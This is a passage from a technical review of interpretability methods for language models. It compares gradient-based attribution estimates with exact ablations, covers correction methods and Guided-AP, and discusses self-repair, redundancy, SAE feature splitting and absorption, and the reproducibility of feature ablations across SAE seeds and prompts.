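On the names task, five steps removed most of the error for every model except Pythia-410M. For that model, the edits were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps reduced the error to 18.0%, only slightly better than no correction.

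On the factual tasks, every method left large errors. This is surprising because, as Zhang and Wang note, integrated gradients for one head at a time should approach the exact ablation effect as the number of points grows. Instead, two different methods converged to nearly the same wrong answers. On the names task with Pythia-410M, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%.

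The score may change too abruptly for the numbers of points used. Or the gradients and the ablations may have measured slightly different changes, for example because they covered different token positions. The results don't show which explanation is right. Researchers who see an error persist in their own work as they add points have good reason to recheck their code and settings.

Neither the multi-step correction nor integrated gradients is clearly more accurate when both use the same amount of compute. Zhang and Wang compared them this way in nine combinations. The differences were too small or uncertain to separate the methods in seven, and the correction was better in the other two by 0.3 percentage points or less. They present the correction as needing less compute because, on the names task with Pythia-410M, five steps were more accurate than integrated gradients with 35 points and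 used less than a third of the compute. But integrated gradients with ten points used the same compute as five steps and was at least as accurate.

One attention head in GPT-2 helps to detect repeated names, and its effect of 0.765 on the names task is the seventh largest. The first-order estimate was 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly flagged the first-order estimate as unreliable, but the corrected estimate was still only about half the true effect.

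For neurons, where the effect is measured matters more than the correction. In Pythia-410M, the typical error was 35.2% for a neuron's input and 4.3% for its output, after the activation function. One correction step lowered the error to 11.7% for inputs but barely changed it for outputs. Edits to the input and the output pass through the same later layers, so the neuron's own activation function appears to cause most of the error for inputs.

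This fits poorly with Zhang and Wang's conclusion that the later layers matter more than the component's own nonlinearity. They base that conclusion partly on the failure of a correction that uses only the activation function's curvature. As written, that correction leaves out how strongly the output score depends on the neuron, so one would expect it to fail. The question of which nonlinearity matters more doesn't arise for an SAE feature edited directly in the residual stream, because all the nonlinearity comes after the edit.

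### Results for SAE features

In an appendix, Zhang and Wang test about 2,500 SAE features in each of two layers of GPT-2-small, on 50 prompts from the names task. They again take the reference value from a changed prompt.

| Layer | Correlation with ablation, first-order | Mean absolute error, first-order | Mean absolute error, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 |
| 9 | 0.9996 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 |

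The correction reduced the error by more than 80%, but the error was already very small. A correction that is useful for whole attention heads may therefore make no practical difference for features, whose edits are usually much smaller.

Despite this result, estimates for features may still need correcting in other cases. Swapping names probably leaves many features' activations almost unchanged, so those edits are small. When Guo and colleagues set features to zero, the correlation was only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. It is unknown whether a second-order correction would have helped there.

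### Why correcting one feature can cost more than ablating it

A second-order correction for one feature can reuse the original forward pass and the first backward pass, but it also needs its own backward pass. That extra pass alone takes more compute than the forward pass needed to ablate the feature.

Zhang and Wang avoid this by calculating one Hessian-vector product for all the components and taking each component's share. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the first-order estimates. But each share then includes the component's interactions with all the others as well as its own curvature. In the tanh example, the shared calculation gives feature 1 an estimate of 1.70, which happens to be better than the 1.38 from its own correction. But it gives feature 2 an estimate of −0.15 instead of −0.48, which is further from the true −0.43 than the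 uncorrected estimate was.

These interactions can be large. Zhang and colleagues measured them across all 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B on the names task, and found that the median head's combined interactions with the other heads were 77 times as large as its own curvature. A shared correction therefore needs checking against ablations before it is used for single features.

Zhang and colleagues also timed the methods on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The selective methods ablated or corrected 256 neurons in each layer, or about as many as they could in the same time, and kept the first-order estimate for most of the rest. The error here is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect, so it can't be compared with the percentages for attention heads.

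| Method, names task | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimates only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Ablate the neurons with the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Correct 256 neurons with one step each | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Correct 256 neurons with five steps each | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, 8 points each | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
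| Ablate every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with five steps took longer than ablating all 14,336 neurons. In another timing, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 ablations, partly because the ablations ran in batches and the products ran one at a time. The exact ratio depends on the hardware and code, but there is little reason to correct estimates for single components this way when one could ablate the components instead.

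### Learning corrections from a few ablations

Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues' own method, uses exact ablations to correct the estimates for components it doesn't ablate. On a single prompt, many components often have errors of the same sign. Guided-AP uses 64 of its 256 ablations on a sample that covers small, medium and large estimates, and the other 192 on the largest estimates. It adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every component it doesn't ablate.

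Suppose five sampled neurons have ablation effects that exceed their estimates by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. The median error is 0.03, so adding it to an estimate of 0.10 for a neuron that wasn't ablated gives 0.13. The mean error is 0.084 because of one unusual neuron, and adding it to thousands of ordinary estimates would probably make them less accurate.

On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17–26% less error than spending the same time ablating more of the features with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 11–24%.

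The sample used for the correction has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled in two of them. The correction also hardly changes which components rank highest. Ablating the components with the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain comes mostly from many small adjustments to the other components.

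Part of the shared error may come from rounding. Each ablation effect on a prompt is calculated by subtracting an ablated score from the same unablated score, so a rounding error in the unablated score shifts all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with a more precise final step, the improvement on the names task in Gemma-2-9B fell from 17% to 10%, but most of the improvement on factual statements remained.

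Another version of Guided-AP uses errors measured on earlier prompts to correct estimates on new ones. Zhang and colleagues ablated attention heads 1,600 times across 50 prompts, calculated the average error in the first-order estimates for each measured head, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. For factual statements, this cut the error in the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. Using the same ablations directly as estimates of the average effects gave about 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the first-order estimates.

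But on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads on the prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and the errors there may differ from those on other prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If a head's estimates are 0.1 too low on average, adding anything between 0 and 0.2 helps, but adding 0.3 makes the estimates worse.

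Learning the errors also takes time. Zhang and colleagues project that, where the correction helped, it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to recover that time. For studies with fewer prompts, running more ablations was usually a better use of compute.

Guided-AP has not yet been tested on SAE features. Inactive features have no error under zero ablation, so the shift should apply only to active ones. At a single position with 200 active features, ablating all of them takes less than the usual budget of 256, so the method makes more sense for long prompts or several layers.

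### Accuracy for single features and for circuits

Some corrections are designed to find circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour, and a method that does this well can still estimate the effects of single components poorly. Tests of a circuit's faithfulness ablate everything outside it at once, so interactions between the ablated components affect the result. Ablating a single component instead measures its effect with the rest of the model intact.

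A method can improve most estimates but make the few most important ones worse. GIM, the interaction-aware method that freezes the normalization scale, is an example. In Zhang and Wang's test on the five most important heads, it was significantly less accurate than the plain first-order estimate on 12 of 13 tasks. For the names task in GPT-2, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for the plain estimate. In their smaller test on Pythia-410M, which used the median error over all heads, GIM was more accurate than the plain estimate, with an error of 2.6% compared with 4.4%.

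Relevance patching, or RelP (2025), also changes the backward pass, replacing gradients with coefficients from special propagation rules. Zhang and Wang say it finds more faithful circuits, but they left it out of their accuracy comparison because it works with different units. Its success with circuits is a reason to try it, but isn't evidence that it predicts the effect of ablating a single feature.

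Even two measures of faithfulness can rank methods differently. For the names task in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found that integrated gradients with all components moving together gave the circuits that recovered the most performance (3.29, compared with 1.28 for first-order estimates). But the circuits from first-order estimates deviated less from the full model's performance (0.0445, compared with 0.0541 for integrated gradients). In the other five settings, the multi-step correction outperformed both methods on both measures.

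### When to trust, correct or ablate

The choice depends mainly on how many features there are and what the study will claim about them.

1. Rule out coding mistakes with a very small edit before trying any correction.
2. If there are few enough features to ablate, ablate them all. This includes every feature that the study will discuss individually, however reliable its estimate looks.
3. If there are too many, ablate those with the largest estimates and a random sample of the rest.
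4. If the errors in the random sample are small compared with the differences that matter to the claim, keep the estimates. For a ranking, it may be enough that no sampled feature should have been near the top.
5. If most of the sampled errors have the same sign and similar sizes, add their median to the estimates that remain. Check the result on a second random sample, because the median will always look good on the features that produced it.
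6. If the errors vary widely, compare attention weights before and after ablation for the worst cases, and compare their direct effects with their total effects. GradDrop can help to find candidates hidden by cancellation. For edits that are too large for a linear estimate, try a correction that covers all features at once, such as averaging the gradients from the two prompts.
7. Keep a correction only if it brings the estimates closer to ablations that played no part in choosing it. If none does, use the estimates only to decide what to ablate next, and limit the claims to the features that have been ablated.

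## Where the ablation itself misleads

A first-order estimate predicts the effect of ablating a feature, so ablation is the standard for judging the estimate, though not for judging every claim about the feature. The estimate and the ablation result both describe the effect of the same edit, so they can agree closely even if the model doesn't use the feature as a unit.

In the three-dimensional linear example, suppose we remove half of each feature's contribution, so that the removed vector is (1, 0.9, 1.2). The estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.5, which exactly matches the ablation effect, even though the removed vector is an arbitrary mixture of the features' contributions.

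### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can make up for part of what an ablation removes, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the final position with that layer's output on other prompts. They scored the model's output as the logit of its most likely token minus the average logit.

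For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also removes whatever later layers used from that layer. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. In their examples, when they removed an attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation.

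At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, a less drastic edit than removing a whole layer, and tested them on up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. With the sign convention used here, they define self-repair as the direct effect minus the ablation effect, so a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and an ablation effect of 0.2 has a self-repair of 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the direct effect, so removing a head that directly favoured the correct token made that token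 more likely.

Some of the compensation comes from the final normalization, which amplifies what remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda estimate this part at about 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They consider the figure rough, partly because they had to cap extreme ratios before averaging. This part of the compensation also depends on the reference value, which affects how often the stream shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, the stream shrank on 91% of these tokens with a resampled value, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

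A few neurons can account for much of the rest of the compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons that compensate vary with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens, so freezing a fixed set of neurons would not remove the compensation.

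Neither study tested SAE features, and it is unclear how much the later layers compensate for an edit as small as removing one feature.

### How much of the compensation a gradient includes

The first-order estimate includes compensation only if the later layers are already responding to the feature before its removal. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x. The gradient passes through both components, so the estimate and the ablation effect are each 0.3x, while the direct effect is x.

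The estimate and the ablation effect can also disagree when a backup component is inactive until the feature is removed. Suppose the feature adds x = 2 to the score, and a later component adds 1.4 − x when this is positive and nothing otherwise. While the feature is present, the backup adds nothing and doesn't respond to small changes in x, so the estimate is 2. Ablation sets x to 0 and the backup adds 1.4, so the ablation effect is only 0.6.

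| Response of later layers to a feature that adds 2 | Direct effect | First-order estimate | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A later layer cancels 70% of the contribution | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An idle backup replaces 70% of the contribution | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |

Comparing all three quantities therefore helps identify the kind of compensation. Comparing only the estimate with the ablation effect would miss the cancellation in the second row.

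McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation they found as approximately linear in the direct effect across many prompts. For a gradient to capture the compensation accurately, the response must be linear along the edit on a single prompt. An idle backup that always replaced 70% of the ablated contribution would produce the same straight line across prompts, but the gradient would miss all of the compensation.

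Both kinds of response may be present in the model McGrath and colleagues studied. The late MLP layers were already lowering the logit before the ablation, and a gradient can include that response. The attention layer that took over may have been partly a backup. At layer 23 almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers, so the gradient may include more of it there than at earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues didn't compare their ablations with gradients, however.

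If a feature has a large direct effect but a small ablation effect, one can conclude that the model's output on these prompts hardly depends on the feature's presence, but not that the feature contributes nothing. Rushing and Nanda argue that compensation matters less when the aim is only to find important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest. A component with a hundred times the typical effect still stands out if compensation hides 70% of its effect, but components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

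### Redundancy and joint effects

When two parts of a model carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* shows how this can happen within one attention head. Suppose the head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the first position from the softmax, its weight moves to the second and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both, in which case it drops to 0.

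The gradient of the output with respect to the attention score of position j is

sⱼ × sum over the other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Here s is a position's attention weight and g is the rate at which the output rises with that weight. For the first position this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. The estimate and the single ablation agree exactly, but both miss the head's reliance on these positions.

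The paper tested this in Llama-3.2-1B by ablating the two largest attention scores separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. However, the test used cases in which the important positions had similar values of g, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often redundancy distorts ablations in general.

The tanh example shows that features can interact without being interchangeable. The separate ablation effects, 1.77 and −0.43, sum to 1.35. But ablating both features lowers the score from 2.62 to zero, so their joint effect is 2.62. The first-order estimates sum to only 0.08.

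The difference arises because the effect of removing each feature depends on whether the other is still present. If we remove feature 1 first, the score falls by 1.77, and removing feature 2 then lowers it by another 0.85. In the opposite order, removing feature 2 raises the score by 0.43, and removing feature 1 then lowers it by 3.05. The ablation effect of −0.43 correctly measures how much feature 2 lowers the score when feature 1 is present, but feature 2 raises the score when feature 1 is absent.

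Adding a feature back to a run from which both are missing can expose redundancy that removal hides:

| How two features produce an effect of 1 | Remove one, keep the other | Add one back when both are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 |
| Each contributes half independently | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A zero in the first column therefore means only that the feature isn't necessary while the other one is present. A zero in the second column means it isn't sufficient on its own. Both would have to be zero to support the claim that the feature contributes nothing with or without the other.

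Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, apply both tests to all of an SAE's features together, on the names task in GPT-2-small. To test sufficiency, they replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which drops the error term. To test necessity, they replace the reconstruction with the average activation and keep the error term. They compare this with ordinary mean ablation, which also removes the error term.

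Suppose the logit difference is normally 3.3 and falls to 0.3 after mean ablation, but only to 0.9 if the error term stays. The necessity score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8, because the error term alone preserves a fifth of the effect. Standard single-feature ablations also keep the error term, so they leave in place any information it contains about the feature's concept.

Testing all combinations of features is rarely practical, since even 200 active features form 19,900 pairs. Experimenters therefore have to choose groups in advance, such as features that respond to similar text or have similar decoder directions, and compare them with control sets of the same size.

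Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated sets of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B on four tasks that require following a pattern in the prompt, such as copying the word that came after an earlier sequence. For each task and each of three kinds of SAE, the set contained the features that were active at the final position on at least 90% of prompts. They ablated all the features in a set together, using only prompts the model had answered correctly. Each control set had the same number of features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active.

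| Task and kind of SAE | Features ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Average accuracy with control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Copying, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing made-up rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

Ablating the chosen features did more damage than ablating the average control set in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. This is good evidence that the chosen sets matter, but Hoang and colleagues note that it doesn't show that every feature in them is necessary.

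### When one concept is spread over several features

An SAE can also create redundancy or divide a concept in ways that the model doesn't. In feature splitting, several features share what we might expect to be one concept. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Makelov and colleagues also saw SAEs divide what looked like one concept into many features, and reproduced this in toy models.

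Suppose one feature fires on capitalized words that start with L, and another fires on lowercase ones. If knowing that a word starts with L adds 2 logits, and half the test words are capitalized, ablating either feature alone has an average effect of 1, even though the concept's effect is 2 on every word. Ablating both features together gives the correct average of 2.

Chanin and colleagues detect feature splitting by training a small classifier on the activations of the best feature, then the best two, and so on. If adding a feature improves the classifier a lot, this suggests that the feature covers cases the others miss. For the letter L, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, jumped when they added the second feature.

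Absorption is harder to notice. As in the example of the word "short", a general feature may be inactive exactly where a more specific one has taken over its role. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. But when one feature, the child, occurred only together with another, the parent, the SAE learned a feature that combined the two directions, and its feature for the parent became inactive whenever the child was present.

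This happens because the training objective penalises total activation. Suppose the parent and child directions are perpendicular, each with length 1, and both are present with strength 1. If the SAE uses two features, their activations add up to 2. If it uses one combined feature whose direction has length 1, the activation is √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so the penalty favours the combined feature.

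Absorption can distort ablation results in both directions. If the "starts with S" feature has an effect of 2 on 80% of S-words and is inactive on the rest, its average effect across all S-words is 1.6, even if the first letter matters equally for all of them. On the word "short", the ablation effect of the "short" feature includes the effect of the first letter, which a researcher could easily mistake for an effect of the word's meaning.

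To check for absorption, one can train a probe for the concept and look for inputs where the probe detects it but the feature is inactive. Projecting out the probe's direction on those inputs shows whether later layers still use the concept. Without this check, a small ablation effect supports a claim about the SAE's feature but not about the concept in its label.

### Repeating the ablation with another SAE

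If a feature belongs to the model and not just to one training run of the SAE, a second SAE trained from a different random seed should contain a feature whose ablation has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and paired each one with its closest match in each of the other four. The matching was one to one and used only the decoder directions.

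Li then ablated the two features separately and compared how the model's whole output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as long as the first change. For example, a second change in the same direction but half as large would barely pass.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four other SAEs, of 640 |
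|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs, so the passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, most features in the first two settings still failed with at least one other SAE.

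Feature splitting explains few of the failures. When Li replaced the match with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, the number of passing pairs rose only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852.

Similar decoder directions aren't enough, because the two features may be active in different places or to different degrees. Before the later layers act, the squared difference between their contributions, as a fraction of the first contribution's squared length, is

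1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all image positions, and r is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the result is 0.29, above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to half the length. Predictions of which pairs would pass based on this quantity were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so it is a useful way to screen features before running the ablations, and it takes little compute. It can still be wrong, as it was for one pair that differed by 0.178 at the edited layer but by 0.451 at the output.

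If a match fails, removing the vector from the stream on those inputs still had the measured effect, but the failure undermines the claim that the vector is a unit of the model that any good SAE would find. The rate of failed matches in language models is unknown and may be quite different from Li's. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and about 552 features were active at each position in the setting with the fewest passes.

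### Repeating the ablation on other prompts

Ablating a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, but the later layers can turn this into different changes in the logits on different prompts. To measure how much these changes differ, Hoang and colleagues set a feature in the middle of Gemma-2-2B to zero on many prompts where it was active and recorded the change in every token's logit. They then calculated the cosine between the logit changes for every pair of prompts.

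If removing a feature always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, the average cosine is 1. If it has this effect on two prompts and exactly the opposite effect on a third, the three pairwise cosines are 1, −1 and −1, and the average is −1/3. The changes can therefore have some structure even when the average is low, so Hoang and colleagues also tested whether they lay along a few shared directions.

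Few features had a single consistent effect. Effects along a few shared directions were more common among features chosen for their role in recalling a city's country. Features from the pattern-following tasks mostly had effects with no simple shared structure, even though ablating them as a group could greatly reduce accuracy.

The way Hoang and colleagues chose the features probably contributes to this contrast. The pattern-following features had to be active across prompts with many different answers, so they could hardly all promote the same token. The results cover only one layer of one model, but they still give good reason not to describe a feature by the tokens it affects on one prompt.

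When a feature promotes different words on different prompts, the output score determines whether its average effect is informative. Suppose a copying feature raises the logit of the correct answer by 2 on each of 100 prompts, and every prompt has a different answer. Its average effect is 2 if the score is the correct answer's logit, but only about 0.02 if the score is the logit of the same answer on every prompt and the feature doesn't change the other logits. This evidence would support the claim that the feature helps the model copy the right word, but not the claim that it promotes any particular word.
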